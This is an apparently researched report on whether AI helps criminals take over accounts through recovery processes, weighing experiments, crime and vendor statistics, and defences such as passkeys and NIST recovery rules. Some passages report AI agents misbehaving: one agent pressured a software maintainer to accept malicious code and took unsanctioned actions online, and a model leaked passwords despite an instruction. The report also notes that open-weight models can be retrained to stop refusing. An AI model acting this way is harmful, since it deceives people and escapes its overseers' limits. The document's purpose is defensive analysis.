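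No experiment in the table compares attackers with and without AI trying to take over accounts through a recovery process. The experiments with a real comparison group measured only performance on a hacking challenge, stated intentions or clicks. Only Fang and colleagues took over accounts, and they had the victims' cooperation. Multiplying rates from different experiments would not supply the missing comparison, because the people, requests and defences differed each time.

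A company test in October 2025 was more relevant to account recovery. hCaptcha, which sells tools for blocking automated traffic, asked five widely used browser agents to carry out 20 kinds of abuse, including resetting other people's passwords. In its account of the test on the technology news site SecurityBrief, it concluded that the agents' developers had put no meaningful safeguards in place, a conclusion in which it has a commercial interest. The test also examined how agents behave when asked to do harm rather than how many accounts an attacker would gain, and an attacker who requests a password reset still needs access to the recovery channel to benefit from it.

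Tests of liveness checks in remote identity verification record how often false media gets through, but they don't compare attackers who have AI with attackers who have only older tools, such as a printed photograph held up to the camera. They also rarely record what each attempt cost. Nobody has published how much more a forger achieves with AI than without it against the same check on the same budget.

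Simulations such as those by He and colleagues cover persuasion over many turns, but the victim is an AI assistant. Evidence of an AI agent trying to persuade a real human gatekeeper comes mostly from the July 2026 incident that AISI disclosed, in which an agent pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code. SAN's *What is 'Social Engineering?'* reports unsanctioned activity on the live internet in 19 of 122 tests, apparently a broader count than the 10 runs aimed at real people and organisations. The maintainer refused, but could examine the code itself, whereas a helpdesk employee usually has only the caller's story and a few facts to check it against.

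## What crime reports and breach records show

Crime reports cover what the experiments leave out: real criminals, working defences and people who lost money. But whoever files the report seldom knows what tools the criminal used, and nobody outside the criminal group knows what the attack cost. Five kinds of record bear on the question, each with its own blind spots:

| Record | Whom it counts | Whom it misses | How AI use gets in |
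|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the police | Victims who report | Victims who don't report or notice | The victim mentions it |
| Industry fraud figures | Cases that member companies identify | Other companies' customers | Usually as commentators' explanation |
| Banks' reports to regulators | Activity that looks suspicious | Forgeries that still look genuine | Bank staff suspect it |
| AI developers' misuse reports | Customers whom the developer catches | Users of open-weight models or other companies' models | The developer sees the requests |
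| Identity vendors' counts | Checks that the software flags | Forgeries that pass | The software infers it |

### What victims and banks report

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports from the public. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 1,008,597 complaints for 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. It labels 22,364 of them (2.2%) as AI-related, with losses of $893 million. The label means only that the complaint refers to AI, so the count would include someone who lost money on a fake AI trading program even if the fraudster used no AI, and would leave out someone who mistook a cloned voice for a real one.

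The FBI did not use this label in earlier years, so its figures can't be compared over time. Victims lost more than $8 billion to investment fraud, including $632 million in cases where they mentioned AI. The FBI takes the difference as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI is involved, but the difference would be just as large if most of the fraudsters had used no AI.

AI hardly appears in the categories closest to account recovery. Victims mentioned it in 14 of 971 SIM-swap complaints and 460 of 31,675 identity-theft complaints, or about 1.5% of each. Both numbers may be too low, because the FBI's breakdown by crime covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints. SIM-swap victims are also unlikely to notice AI, because they never hear the attacker's call to the carrier.

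SIM-swap complaints to the FBI fell from 1,075 in 2023 to 971 in 2025, and losses fell from $48.8 million to $17.4 million, even though cheap AI callers ought to make SIM swaps more common. In the UK, SIM swaps increased in 2025, according to *AI-driven fraud surge puts UK mobile banking and online accounts at risk* (Poddar, 2026). The article links the increase to AI and uses data from Cifas, a fraud-prevention organisation whose member companies file the cases. Criminals in both countries can use the same AI models, so the opposite trends are probably partly due to local conditions, such as carriers' procedures or who does the reporting.

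Account takeover has no category of its own in the FBI's figures, which makes it hard to track. The annual report gives about 4,700 complaints and $359.7 million in losses for 2025. But the FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025), a November warning, gives more than 5,100 complaints and more than $262 million in losses since January. The full-year complaint count is lower than the November one, so the FBI must have counted differently, possibly because its analysts can reclassify complaints as cases develop. The November definition covered only financial, payroll and health savings accounts, so it left out hijacked email and social media accounts.

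British figures come mostly from companies. Cifas members filed more than 444,000 fraud cases in 2025, a record and 6% more than in 2024. RegTech Analyst's *Fraud rises 6% as identity crime dominates UK cases* reports that 72% of these, or about 320,000, involved identity fraud or account takeover. Filings can rise because fraud has grown or because members have become better at spotting it.

Banks and card companies report fraud separately to their trade association, UK Finance, which publishes the totals in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). The report's closest category to account takeover is remote banking fraud, in which a criminal gets into someone's bank account online, by phone or through an app. Nasdaq Verafin, a partner in the report, puts the 2025 total at 37,646 cases, up 11%, and losses at £104.4 million, down 27%. The average loss per case therefore fell by about a third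 (0.73 ÷ 1.11 ≈ 0.66). UK Finance counts each defrauded card or account as a case, so one victim can appear several times.

Losses to ID fraud in the UK also fell, from £61.5 million in 2024 to £54 million in 2025, according to FICO's *UK Demonstrates Resilience in the Face of Relentless Social Engineering Tactics*. FICO, which sells fraud-detection software, credits better prevention. These two kinds of loss fell in 2025 despite any help AI gave criminals, but they might have fallen further without AI.

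### Suspicions and bans

The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) receives reports of suspicious activity from banks. In an alert on deepfakes, which are realistic images, video or audio made with AI, FinCEN (2024) wrote that reports of their suspected use had increased since 2023, but gave no number. Criminals had used identities that banks suspected were AI-generated to open new accounts, rather than to take over existing ones, and had laundered money through them.

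Banks often discovered the forgeries only when they rechecked a customer's documents after opening the account, so any early count misses some successful forgeries. A customer's photograph that matches one in an online gallery of AI-generated faces is strong evidence that AI was used, but a mismatch between two documents could equally come from a forgery made without AI.

FinCEN asked banks to mark suspicious activity reports about deepfake fraud with a standard label. American Banker's *Treasury warns banks deepfake fraud is on the rise* reported that FinCEN was expected to release an analysis of the labelled data. The publications listed in FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) include trend analyses of fentanyl and Chinese money-laundering networks, but none of deepfakes. Banks filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports of all kinds that year, up from 4.7 million. Counting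 reports on one topic is feasible, since FinCEN later analysed 33,904 reports about suspected cryptocurrency investment scams. In its first years, a count of labelled deepfake reports would rise as more banks learned to use the label, even if deepfake fraud did not increase.

AI developers are the only group in the table that can watch the AI being used. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on customers they have banned for misuse, including fraud. These reports can show that a criminal used a model to research a victim or write a script. But they are mostly case studies the company chose, and the developer rarely learns whether a helpdesk believed the script. The developer also can't know what the same person would have achieved without the model. More bans may mean more criminals or closer monitoring, and the reports don't include criminals who run open-weight models privately.

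### A 165% rise in detected deepfakes

Companies that sell identity checks publish the most dramatic numbers. Entrust's *The Professionalization of Fraud* reports that the company's deepfake detections rose 165% in a year, to an average of one every three minutes. The report's 2026 data cover September 2025 to August 2026.

Detections can rise because the company runs more checks, because its software gets better or because attackers try more often. The following invented numbers all produce a 165% rise:

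| | Checks run | Deepfakes tried | Share detected | Detected | Missed per 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 | 4.0 |
| More checks | 2,650,000 | 13,250 | 20% | 2,650 | 4.0 |
| Better detection | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 53% | 2,650 | 2.4 |
| More attacks | 1,000,000 | 13,250 | 20% | 2,650 | 10.6 |

The same headline could be true of a service that has become safer or of one that now misses more than twice as many fakes per check. The headline is even harder to interpret because detections include genuine customers whom the software mistakes for deepfakes.

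Entrust doesn't publish the number of checks or the number of deepfakes that got through, but its other figures offer a clue. It reports that injection attacks rose 224% in number and 40% as a rate. If both figures cover the same checks and the same period, the number of checks grew by a factor of:

3.24 ÷ 1.40 ≈ 2.3

Deepfake detections rose by 165%, but if Entrust ran 2.31 times as many checks, detections per check would have risen by only about 15% (2.65 ÷ 2.31 ≈ 1.15). Most of the increase would then come from the additional checks. Entrust's document fraud rate fell from 3.1% to 2.5%, the lowest it has recorded, but the same growth in checks would mean the number of fraudulent documents rose by nearly 90%.

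In Entrust's figures, reports of social engineering (fraud that works by manipulating people) rose 75-fold in two years, but their share of all reports rose only twelvefold. The total number of reports must therefore have grown about sixfold.

Entrust's regional figures don't fit its headline. It reports deepfake growth of 462% in Europe, 2,200% in the Americas and 116% in Asia Pacific, and gives Europe the largest share of deepfakes and Asia Pacific the second largest. Overall growth would be lowest if Europe and Asia Pacific had equal numbers and the Americas had almost none:

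2 ÷ (1/5.62 + 1/2.16) ≈ 3.12

That is a rise of 212%, well above 165%. The total may include countries outside the three regions, or the regional figures may measure something else. Either way, the 165% figure is a poor basis for estimating how fast attacks are growing.

Readers also can't compare this figure directly with those in earlier editions. Entrust's *Deepfakes, Social Engineering, and Injection Attacks on the Rise* (2025) reported that deepfakes made up one in five biometric fraud attempts. Technology Magazine's *Entrust* cites a 58% rise in deepfake selfies, a narrower category, from the same edition.

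Vendors tend to interpret a rise in fraud as a growing threat, and a fall as a sign that the threat has become subtler. Entrust attributes its lower document fraud rate to criminals becoming more professional. TransUnion's *The Impersonation Epidemic Drives Costly Fraud Attacks* (2026) explains a fall in suspected digital fraud, to 3.8%, as a shift towards sophisticated attacks. Both companies sell protection against fraud, and an explanation that fits both a rise and a fall needs other evidence. Entrust offers some evidence by reporting that forgeries of medium sophistication rose from about 2% of document fraud to 39% in a single year. Criminals may have changed their methods that quickly, but Entrust may also have changed how it grades forgeries.

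Entrust also reports that account takeover now makes up 52% of fraud in banking. That share can rise even while takeovers fall, if fraud on new accounts falls faster. This could have happened here, since Entrust says fraud rates at traditional banks have dropped 81% since 2024.

### Prices in criminal markets

An advertised price is what a seller hopes to charge for something that may not work, so it isn't direct evidence of what an attack costs. *Hack for Hire* reports that most of the services hired for the study never got into an account. Similarly, the fee advertised for automated fraudulent calls covers only access to the tool, and the seller has an incentive to exaggerate how many calls succeed. Security companies that publicise such services also have some interest in making them sound capable.

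Prices that buyers pay only after a successful break-in are more informative. A steady fall in those prices would suggest that takeovers had become cheaper to carry out, though a large password leak could also lower them.

### A comparison that could show uplift

Field records could reveal AI's effect if they gave attempts, successes and losses for each recovery channel, before and after a capability spread. Attacks may grow for unrelated reasons, such as a recession or a big data leak, so researchers also need a channel for which AI does little. They can then calculate:

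relative growth = (after ÷ before, exposed channel) ÷ (after ÷ before, comparison channel)

Suppose takeovers through helpdesk calls rise from 100 to 180 a month, while takeovers through mailboxes whose passwords criminals already have rise from 1,000 to 1,200. The relative growth is 1.8 ÷ 1.2 = 1.5, so helpdesk takeovers are 50% more common than if they had followed the general trend.

UK Finance's figures allow a rough test of the method, using lost and stolen card fraud as the comparison because stealing a card needs no AI. In 2025, lost and stolen card cases rose 2% and losses fell 2%. Relative to this fraud, remote banking cases grew by about 9% (1.11 ÷ 1.02), but losses shrank by about 26% (0.73 ÷ 0.98). Neither measure isolates AI's effect, because no particular AI capability arrived at the start of 2025 and banks kept changing their defences.

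Separate figures for attempts and successes would help explain such a result. If AI mainly makes attempts cheaper, attempts should multiply while the success rate stays level or falls, and the average loss should shrink as criminals turn to less wealthy victims. If AI makes the deception more convincing, the success rate should rise. The smaller average loss in remote banking is consistent with cheaper attempts, but also with banks stopping payments sooner.

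Growth in ordinary business can produce a similar pattern. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026) covers payments that apps make directly from British bank accounts. It found more frequent but smaller frauds in early 2026, averaging £676. Firms told Open Banking Limited that fraud was growing broadly in line with the number of payments, so the increase can be explained without AI.

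The comparison assumes that both channels would have followed the same trend without AI, which researchers can partly check against earlier years. It also assumes that attackers don't switch channels. If criminals move from stolen mailboxes to helpdesk calls, one count falls and the other rises, so the ratio exaggerates the effect. Researchers could detect this by checking the total across all channels.

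There is also no single date when AI became available to attackers, which makes it difficult to compare crime before and after. Comparing languages might help, because convincing AI voices may reach some languages well before others. If helpdesk fraud rose first in those languages, chance and general trends would be less likely explanations. Even a clear result would show only how much crime AI had added, and estimating the attackers' costs would still require experiments or seized records.

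### Numbers that services hold but rarely publish

Much of the data for this comparison should already exist in services' logs. A service can count the recovery requests it receives through each channel, how many it grants and how many come from the same device. Its support records should show which recoveries staff later reversed because the real owner complained. These reversals are the nearest thing to a count of confirmed takeovers. The records should also show how many people recovered an account only after an earlier refusal, which gives a rough measure of false rejection. Phone carriers can count the phone-number transfers they reversed as fraudulent.

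Companies mostly release these numbers when something forces them to, as with Meta's notice about the Instagram takeovers. Totals pooled across many services would show the trend without identifying the weakest service.

Identity vendors could settle much of the argument about the 165% rise by publishing the number of checks and running this year's detector on a sample of last year's recordings, where the law lets them keep such data. If the new detector found many fakes that the old one had missed, better detection would explain part of the rise. Banks similarly exposed many of the forgeries reported to FinCEN by re-examining old documents.

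Helpdesks that record calls perhaps have the most useful evidence. Reviewers could take a random sample of calls that led to account recoveries that were later reversed, and estimate how many callers used an artificial voice. They would also need to review some calls from genuine customers in the same way, to learn how often the method wrongly flags a voice as artificial. A caller with a human voice might still have used a model to research the victim.

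## Which defences hold up when attempts become cheap

To choose its defences, a service needs to know what an impostor has to supply and whether automation makes that easier to produce. It doesn't need to know how many of its attackers use AI. Convincing voices, forged licences and well-researched stories get easier to make as models improve, but AI does little to help an attacker extract the private key stored on someone's phone or shorten a two-day wait.

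In the earlier invented example of the cost formula, an AI-assisted attempt cost $4.50 and succeeded 2% of the time, so each account cost the attacker $225. A defence that lowered the success rate to 1 in 10,000 would raise that to $45,000. If better AI then halved the cost of an attempt, the attacker would still pay $22,500 per account.

| Defence | What an impostor needs | How much AI helps | Main cost to owners |
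|---|---|---|---|
| Staff judgement | A good story and some facts | A lot | Inconsistent decisions |
| Remote document and face check | Convincing false media | A lot | False rejection |
| Passkey or security key | The device, or the account that copies the passkey | Little | Lockout if every copy is lost |
| Saved recovery code | The code | Little, unless the owner reads it out to a caller | Keeping the code safe for years |
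| Recovery contact | The contact's cooperation | Somewhat | Depending on someone else |
| Waiting period with notices | An owner who doesn't react | Little | Delay |
| Visit in person | Someone willing to turn up | Little | Travel |

### Passkeys and backup keys

A passkey gives a fraudulent caller or a look-alike site nothing to use. *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* (Büttner and Gruschka, 2025) compares passkeys with passwords on 25 criteria and rates every type of passkey as resistant to phishing, guessing and impersonation by someone who has researched the victim. The ratings are based on reasoning about the design rather than an experiment, but that reasoning holds however good the attacker's AI is.

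A device-bound passkey never leaves the phone or security key that created it, so losing the device means losing the passkey. Someone who keeps one on a security key and wants a spare has to buy two keys, at $30 to more than $100 each. A synced passkey survives on the owner's other devices, but its safety depends mostly on the company that stores and copies it. Büttner and Gruschka found that some of these companies let one master password open both the customer's account and the stored credentials.

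A spare credential helps because its owner may never need account recovery. NIST requires services to let people register several credentials and recommends encouraging everyone to keep at least two. WhatsApp now allows several passkeys per account (Kovacs, *WhatsApp Adds Multiple Passkeys and Stronger 2SV in Account Security Update*, 2026). More than a billion of its users have added at least one passkey, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp launches three new account security updates* (2026).

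Most websites are further behind. Bhardwaj and Sastry (2026), in *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild*, sent an automated browser to the 100,000 most popular sites on a March 2025 list and found passkey sign-in at 9,397. The share was 20% among the top 100 sites and 6.9% among those ranked 50,000 to 100,000. The true shares are probably higher, because the browser couldn't examine about 22,000 sites and missed passkey sign-in on 20 of the 163 sites that a public directory lists as accepting it.

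Many of the 9,397 sites support passkeys only by letting people sign in through another company, such as Google. An attacker who gets through that company's recovery process can then enter the site too.

Sites also tend to offer passkeys alongside passwords. McConvey (2026) reports in *Gains in passkey adoption as primary authentication option lag behind availability* that passkeys are still a secondary way to sign in, based on data from Dashlane, a password-manager company. An account that accepts both is only as safe as its password, so Büttner and Gruschka advise these sites to keep recommending a second factor or to check for unusual sign-ins.

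### Owners who can't evict an intruder

Townsend (2026), in *New Phishing Toolkit Uses Passkeys to Maintain Access After Password Resets*, reports that criminals can also add their own passkey to a victim's account, and that this passkey keeps working after the owner changes the password and ends every open session.

In *Maybe there's only one passkey?* (2026), Daffalla, Myers and colleagues tested whether people could recover an account after an intruder who briefly knew the password had registered a passkey. They asked 31 participants to investigate simulated break-ins of this kind on three popular services, for a total of 59 investigations. Participants had to remove the intruder's passkey, change the password and end the intruder's sessions. Fourteen participants had technical degrees, and seven worked as consultants who help abuse survivors secure their accounts.

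No participant completed all of this without help. Twenty needed a hint even to identify the intruder's passkey. One service labelled both passkeys with the name of the software that stored them, so the owner's and the intruder's looked almost the same. Six participants thought changing the password would remove the passkeys.

Daffalla and colleagues call many of the failures "false finishes", in which people stop because they wrongly believe the account is safe. Thirteen participants completed a guided security check that left out passkeys, and six of them then saw no need to look further. After people removed the intruder's passkey from the account, two services told them to delete it from the device that held it as well. This caused the opposite confusion, because the device belonged to the intruder and removing the passkey from the account was already enough.

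The researchers gave hints whenever someone got stuck, so some participants might have succeeded alone with more time. But all the participants had university degrees, and Daffalla and colleagues expect people to fail more often in real life. If attacks took less effort, this skill would matter more, because more owners would have to remove an intruder. An owner who notices an intrusion but doesn't remove the intruder's passkey leaves the intruder with access to the account.

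Services can prevent some of these cases by making it harder to add a credential. NIST requires the person adding one to first sign in at the highest security level that both the account and the new credential support. In the experiment, the owner's account already had a passkey, yet two of the three services let the intruder add another using only the password. NIST's rule would probably have required the intruder to sign in with the existing passkey.

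Evicting the intruder quickly is dangerous for some owners. Several of the consultants wanted to discuss safety with the client before removing anything, because an abusive partner would notice the loss of access and might retaliate.

### NIST's rules for recovery

SP 800-63B-4, the volume of NIST's guidelines that covers signing in (Temoshok and colleagues), sets recovery requirements that depend on two scales. The authenticator assurance level (AAL) describes how strong the sign-in is. AAL1 allows a single factor, AAL2 requires two, and AAL3 also requires a cryptographic key that can't leave its hardware. The identity assurance level (IAL) describes how thoroughly the service checked the person's identity. IAL3 requires an attended check in person.

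NIST recognises three kinds of recovery code: one the owner saved in advance, one the service issues at the time, and one sent to a recovery contact.

| Strongest sign-in the account supports | What recovery requires |
|---|---|
| AAL1 | One code from any of the three sources |
| AAL2 | Codes from two different sources, or one code plus another credential still registered to the account, or a repeat of the original identity check |
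| AAL3, identity checked at IAL1 or IAL2 | The same as AAL2 |
| AAL3, identity checked at IAL3 | A biometric match with the sample taken in person at enrolment |

An emailed code and a texted code both count as issued codes, so together they don't meet the AAL2 rule. The rule is much stricter than the practice at 12 of 33 two-factor sites, where Wang and colleagues found that a single factor was enough. A service may also use its own method, such as a conversation with support staff, but it has to analyse the risk and document the method.

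The AAL2 rule still has a gap because a password counts as a registered credential. Someone with the password and an emailed code can replace a lost second factor, as Amft and colleagues did at 20 of 65 sites. This helps an owner who has lost a phone, but it would also let in a thief who had stolen the password and gained access to the mailbox. NIST wrote the rules for US government services, so most companies can choose weaker ones.

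A service can reduce both lockout and theft by accepting any two of three credentials. Tuta, an encrypted email service, does this for users who turn on two-factor authentication. They can get back in with any two of their password, second factor and recovery code. Suppose an owner has a 5% chance of losing each credential, a thief has a 5% chance of stealing each one, and all these events are independent:

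| Rule | Owner locked out | Thief gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two credentials | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Both of two credentials | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |

The benefit disappears if one phone holds two of the three, since losing or stealing the phone then affects both.

### Recovery codes

A saved recovery code is a random string that the owner stores for emergencies. NIST requires at least 64 random bits, or about 18 quintillion possibilities, so an AI model can't guess a code any more easily than an ordinary program can. The service must accept each code only once and then issue a replacement.

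Recovery codes fail mostly because people lose them. In *A Mixed-Methods Study on User Experiences and Challenges of Recovery Codes*, Höltervennhoff, Wöhler and colleagues (2024) surveyed 281 Tuta users. Of the 229 who knew about the recovery code, only 15% stored it in more than one place or way, and 34% kept it in a password manager, which doesn't help if they lose access to the password manager.

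Twenty-nine of the users had tried to recover an account. Twenty succeeded and seven lost the account for good, two of them after entering a recovery code that didn't work. These numbers are small, and the true failure rate could be higher because the survey went out in Tuta's newsletter, which people who had lost their accounts might never have received. About a third of the users who knew about the code thought support staff could help someone who had lost both password and code, or weren't sure, but staff can't restore the encrypted messages.

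A recovery code also works for anyone who has it. It protects against an attacker who poses as the owner when contacting the service, but an attacker can also call the owner, pose as the service and ask for the code. Figueiredo and colleagues' role-play showed that an AI caller can obtain sensitive information this way, so cheap calls are a bigger threat to codes than to passkeys.

### Recovery contacts

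A recovery contact is a trusted person who can help an account's owner regain access. Blessing and colleagues found that none of the 300 most popular websites offered this in May 2024, though 5 of 22 encrypted services did. Google introduced recovery contacts for personal accounts in October 2025. It allows up to ten and advises choosing people who can respond within 15 minutes (*Add, manage & use recovery contacts*).

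An impostor has to find out who the account's recovery contact is and then deceive someone who knows the owner. AI can help with both, for example by cloning the owner's voice. But a friend can check in ways that helpdesk staff rarely can, by ringing the owner back, asking about something only the two of them know, or insisting on meeting.

NIST gives contacts an extra 24 hours to pass on a code, which leaves time for such a check. Google's 15-minute limit suits an owner in a hurry but leaves less time to check.

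Contacts also go out of date. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often forgot whom they had chosen, and NIST recommends a yearly reminder to review them. A former partner who is still on the list could be more dangerous than a stranger.

### Waiting periods and notices

If a share d of owners see the warning during a waiting period and cancel the recovery, only 1 − d of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded still do, so the cost per compromised account rises by a factor of:

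1 ÷ (1 − d)

If 80% of owners see the notice and object, the factor is 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. In the invented example, the cost with AI would rise from $225 to $1,125, and the cost without AI from $500 to $2,500. The uplift stays at 2.2 because both costs rise by the same factor, so a study that reported only uplift would miss that the notice prevents four fifths of the takeovers.

A delay protects an account mainly because the owner can object before it ends. The delay alone does little to stop an automated attacker, since an AI agent can start a thousand recoveries and come back two days later, as could a human caller who kept track of the dates.

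*Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?* describes a waiting period at a large service. In one set-up, a person who could prove control of the registered phone but not the mailbox had to wait 48 hours for a reset email, while the service warned the account's owner. The service offered this route only from a browser it recognised.

The 80% in the example may be optimistic. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a study of people whom a professional network had asked by email to reset their passwords after a data breach. Fewer than half did. If half of owners objected to a fraudulent recovery, the attacker's cost would only double. A warning that someone is taking over the account might get a better response than a request to change a password, but only if people believe it. Nine of Daffalla and colleagues' participants at first suspected that the genuine security notices were phishing.

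An intruder may control the owner's mailbox, so NIST requires services to support at least two notification addresses and send each notice to all of them. Postal addresses are usually exempt, but the service must also send a letter if the only non-postal address is the one that received the recovery code. Each notice must explain what to do if the owner didn't request the change.

Attackers may also change the contact details before they start a recovery. According to Google's *Set up recovery options*, Google may keep sending codes to the old details for seven days after a change, which gives the real owner a way to regain access.

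Some owners will never object during the waiting period because they have abandoned the account or are in hospital, and the wait does not protect them if an attacker can tell which accounts are inactive. A two-day wait also keeps honest users from their messages or money. An intruder who is already inside may cancel the real owner's recovery, so the service needs another way to decide who owns the account, such as a visit in person or a repeat of the original identity check.

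### Rate limits

A six-digit code has a million possible values. If a service allows five guesses, an attacker has a 1 in 200,000 chance of finding the code, whether a person, a script or an AI agent does the guessing. Without a limit, a simple program could try every value, so short codes depend on the guess limit.

Some encrypted services let people recover their data with a short PIN and keep the encryption key in hardware that limits the number of guesses. Blessing and colleagues describe one design that allows ten tries at a four-digit PIN. If people chose PINs at random, an attacker would succeed 0.1% of the time (10 ÷ 10,000), but many choose birthdays, which are easier to guess. An attacker who found a hardware flaw that bypassed the limit could try every PIN within hours. Newer designs divide the key among hardware from several manufacturers, so one flaw isn't enough. People forget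 even short PINs, and 12% of participants in one study said they did so at least occasionally.

Limits on attempts also restrict persuasion, as long as the service counts attempts across every channel. If a caller who fails with one employee can try another who has no record of the failure, an AI agent can keep calling until someone gives in. The service should also count attempts by phone number and device, because an attacker may make only one attempt on each of many accounts.

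Slowing later attempts, or sending them to a stronger check, avoids the deliberate lockouts that OWASP warns about.

### Risk-based recovery and honest users

Risk-based recovery applies stronger checks only to requests that look suspicious. Between 2021 and 2023, *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?* tested five services already known to assess the risk of ordinary sign-ins. The researchers recovered their own accounts from both familiar and unfamiliar browsers and locations. Google, LinkedIn and Amazon varied their checks with the risk, and the other two showed no sign of doing so.

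The extra checks varied greatly in strength. One service asked for an old password or a second factor that the owner had set up earlier. The other two added only a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. The researchers ranked the checks by how much they would hinder someone who already controlled the mailbox, with a CAPTCHA lowest, background knowledge next, and a second factor set up in advance highest.

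AI widens the gap between a second factor and the defences ranked below it. Software could already solve some CAPTCHAs, and a model that can search and read makes background facts easier to collect, but neither ability gives an attacker the owner's second factor. A service that detects a suspicious request and responds with a puzzle therefore loses much of the benefit of detecting it.

Nearly all requests come from genuine users, which is the reason not to give everyone the strictest check. Suppose a service receives a million recovery requests, of which 100 are malicious, and uses a check that stops 99% of attackers and refuses 5% of genuine users. The check stops 99 attacks and turns away 49,995 genuine users, or about 505 for every attack stopped.

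Now suppose the service can identify a risky group that contains 90 of the 100 attackers and 2% of genuine users, and applies the check only to that group:

| Who faces the check | Attacks stopped | Genuine users turned away |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 99 | 49,995 |
| Risky requests only | 89 | 1,000 |

The service lets through ten more attacks but refuses about 49,000 fewer people. But the 2% is probably too low for account recovery. Someone who has just lost a phone is likely to be using an unfamiliar device, so the people who most need recovery often look suspicious.

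Cheaper attacks might also justify a check that was unreasonable before, because a larger share of requests would be malicious. If 10,000 of the million requests were malicious, checking everyone would stop 9,900 attacks and turn away 49,500 honest users, or five for each attack stopped. The check would still turn away almost as many honest users as before, but offering them a waiting period or a branch visit would do less harm than a final refusal.

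Risk signals can also be unreliable. In the experiments, one service's procedure changed from one day to the next even though the account, browser and network stayed the same, and a route that had once restored access later failed. None of the three services' help pages explained that the required proof depends on the circumstances, although Google's did suggest using a familiar device and location. Risk signals give little protection against a partner or housemate who shares the owner's computer and Wi-Fi.

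### Calling back and digital credentials

A helpdesk can end a suspicious call and ring the employee or customer back on a number already on record. The impostor's voice and story then matter much less, because the check depends on who answers the phone. A call-back takes a few minutes of staff time, and a company can add a second call to the employee's manager.

Calling back fails if the impostor has taken over the owner's number in a SIM swap, so the helpdesk should distrust a number that has recently changed or moved to a new SIM card. It should never call a number the caller has just supplied. Calling back also can't help an owner whose only phone is missing.

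A digital identity credential replaces the photograph of a passport or licence with data cryptographically signed by the issuer. The owner keeps the credential in a phone app, and the service checks the signature with the issuer's public key. An AI-generated picture of a licence would fail because it has no valid signature. The credential therefore avoids the weakness that most document checks showed in the Homeland Security tests.

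The issuer then has to stop impostors from getting credentials in someone else's name, because every service that trusts the issuer will accept those credentials. The issuer also has to replace credentials when people lose their phones. This is another form of account recovery, so a weak replacement process could undermine many services at once. Requiring an in-person check for replacements would limit remote attacks, but it would also make replacement hard for people who live far from an office or can't travel.

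Digital credentials suit banks and government services better than a discussion forum, which may have no record of its users' legal names. Users also give up some privacy, although a well-designed credential can prove one fact, such as a name, without revealing the rest of the document.

### Rules that nobody can override

A fixed rule prevents a change until a condition is met, whatever anyone says. For example, the support software might keep the reset button disabled until the claimant enters a valid code. Even if an impostor fools the employee or AI assistant handling the request, neither can complete the reset without the code.

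In Lee and colleagues' test, nine SIM swaps went through even though the caller had answered no question correctly. Software that required a correct PIN would have stopped all nine. Meta's promised repair to its Instagram recovery tool is also a rule enforced by software.

A written instruction is weaker than a rule enforced by software. In Ahmed and colleagues' test, an instruction to check the official address reduced GPT-5-mini's leaks but didn't stop them all. A separate program that blocked passwords from being sent to any other address would work even when the model didn't follow the instruction.

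Rules can contain mistakes too, as Meta's code did, so the service needs to test them with requests it should refuse. Many of the weaknesses Rao and Sonkeri found in their audit were in steps that don't involve staff.

A recovery condition with no exceptions locks out owners who can't meet it, as Amft and colleagues found at the ten sites that refused to make any. A service that wants to allow exceptions can make them slow and require more than one person's approval. Blessing and colleagues describe an encrypted email service where two employees must each use a separate key to restore a customer's access. An impostor then has to get past both employees, but the second approval adds little if that employee relies on the first one's notes, so each should check different evidence.

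### Safeguards in the AI models

The companies that develop AI models can also make attacks harder through refusals, monitoring and account bans. Refusals work best when a request is openly criminal. Mai and colleagues found that they are less reliable when an attacker presents the request as security research. A script for an impostor's call can also look much like one for an owner who has lost a phone. Models that refused all such requests would also fail people who need help getting back into their accounts.

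Monitoring can use evidence that a single request doesn't contain. A request for help with one lost account is ordinary, but it is unusual for a customer's AI agent to phone hundreds of helpdesks under different names. The developer can ban that customer and warn the services involved. However, finding such cases requires the developer to examine customers' activity, which reduces their privacy, and it may wrongly ban a company that handles support calls for legitimate clients.

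The value of a ban depends on how quickly it comes. Suppose the attacker in the invented example has to spend $50 to replace each banned account with the AI developer:

| Attempts before a ban | Added cost per attempt | Cost per compromised account | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bans | $0 | $225 | 2.2 |
| 100 | $0.50 | $250 | 2.0 |
| 10 | $5.00 | $475 | 1.05 |

Bans after ten attempts would remove nearly all of the financial advantage. Bans after 100 would hardly affect it.

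Voice-cloning companies can also check for consent. Before copying a voice, the company can ask the speaker to read a random sentence aloud and compare that recording with the sample. This would stop someone who had only found a recording of the victim online, unless they could also fake the new sentence. The consent check is itself a remote identity check, so it can accept a fake voice or reject a genuine speaker. It also doesn't protect a helpdesk that has never heard the customer, because an attacker can use any plausible voice there.

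Open-weight models limit how effective all these safeguards can be, because anyone can run one without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing. If an open-weight model could do the hypothetical attacker's work for $1.00 per attempt instead of $0.50, each compromised account would cost $250. The attacker would switch to it whenever bans pushed the commercial model's cost per account above that, so even bans after ten attempts would leave an uplift of 2.

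Safeguards on the leading models can still delay attackers who need the most capable AI, until open-weight models catch up. AISI estimated that this delay lasts months for hacking. It may be shorter for account recovery, because a less capable model can probably handle a routine helpdesk call.
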